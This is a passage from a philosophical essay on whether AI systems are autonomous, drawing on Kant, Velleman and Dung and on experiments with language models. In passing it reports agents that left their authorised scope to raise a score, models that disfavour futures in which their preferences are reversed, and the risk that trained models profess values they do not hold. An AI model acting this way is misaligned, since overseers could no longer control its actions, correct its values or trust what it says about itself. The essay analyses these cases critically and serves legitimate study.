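One of Szeider's runs came close to a direct test of Velleman's theory that an intention is an expectation that helps to make itself true. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it would begin the next cycle by sending the operator a message about predictability, but it began by reading its own notes. The expectation apparently had no influence on what the model did. The model called the outcome a "fascinating result", wrote that consulting itself first was consistent with its nature, and next predicted only that it would do *something* internal. The new prediction was easier to fulfil but gave the model less information about what it would do, much as "I am going to move" would give the example agent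 almost none. However, this was a single run, and a person's prediction about tomorrow morning may fail in the same way.

### Whose values they are

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, distinguish setting goals from reflecting critically on the values behind them, and think full personal autonomy requires both. They compare current AI systems to people with severely oppressive upbringings, because training imposes a system's values and the system can't revise them.

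A woman with such an upbringing may come to question it at forty, and we think she had the capacity to do so all along. Formosa and colleagues deny that current AI systems have this capacity, but they argue from how the systems work and cite no test. Ward knew of no evaluation of whether a system can reflect on its goals and change them itself, which shows at most that nobody had measured this capacity.

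In its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic sets out the values it wants the model to have and hopes that Claude will hold them as its own. If Claude did, the fact that a company wrote them first would count against its autonomy no more than learning a rule from a parent counts against an adult's. But training on such a document might also teach a model to say that it endorses the values even if it doesn't, so such statements are weak evidence of endorsement.

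Outsiders can change a model's expressed values fairly easily. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model on about 10,000 answers from a simulated citizens' assembly, and its preferences moved towards the assembly's, even in situations outside the training. They also found that larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. A machine that reasoned by the finality argument would give the same rankings as one loyal to its values, without ever considering whether those values were any good. To test for reflection, researchers could offer a model good and bad arguments for changing a value and check whether only the good ones had a lasting effect.

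In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its target of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that people still set its research priorities. For Kant, the fact that people set these priorities wouldn't settle whether the system is autonomous, just as being assigned tasks doesn't settle whether a nurse is autonomous.

### Acting without permission

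In 2026 some developers' agents acted outside the scope that people had authorised, which shows a kind of independence. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* distinguishes this independence from acting for reasons. For Dung, a system is more autonomous the more it functions without anyone's intervention, and the more it relies on what it has learned instead of what its designer built in. Cats are highly autonomous by this standard. Acting for reasons may also require a system to recognise its reasons as reasons, and to approve or reject them.

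Kant's self-legislation requires holding oneself to a principle even when it gets in the way of one's other aims. An agent that leaves its authorised scope to get closer to a high score has not given itself a law in this sense. It has replaced one conditional rule, "stay within these limits, if you are to follow instructions", with another, "go beyond them, if that raises the score". Disregarding instructions is not enough for self-legislation, since a clerk who steals from the till does that too. An agent could hold itself to a principle while obeying an order or while refusing a wicked one.

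### What behaviour can't settle

Researchers can test whether an agent's preferences are consistent, whether it keeps to a plan under pressure, and whether its predictions about itself come true. They can also edit the reasons it has written down to see whether those reasons affect what it does. Tests of a model alone can't establish that it has a status others must recognise, because that status depends partly on how people treat it. To tell an aim from a habit in a system such as Absolute Zero, researchers would have to change the conditions after training.

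Tests also cannot show that an agent acts from duty, but for a different reason. A shopkeeper who gives correct change behaves the same whether he acts from duty or to keep his customers. An experimenter could remove the customers' gratitude, the risk of discovery, and every other incentive she could think of, one by one. If he stopped being honest, his honesty had depended on one of them, but if he stayed honest, it might still depend on an incentive she had overlooked. For a language model, that incentive could be a habit of pleasing people left over from training.

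Studying a model's internals would help only up to a point. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's preferences from its internal activity. Researchers might similarly find activity that marks a statement as a lie, suppress it, and see whether the model starts lying. If it did, that would be good evidence that recognising lies had affected its behaviour. Researchers would still have to find out whether the model had avoided lies because of the form of the maxim or because training penalised them. Kant doubted that people could answer this kind of question even about themselves.
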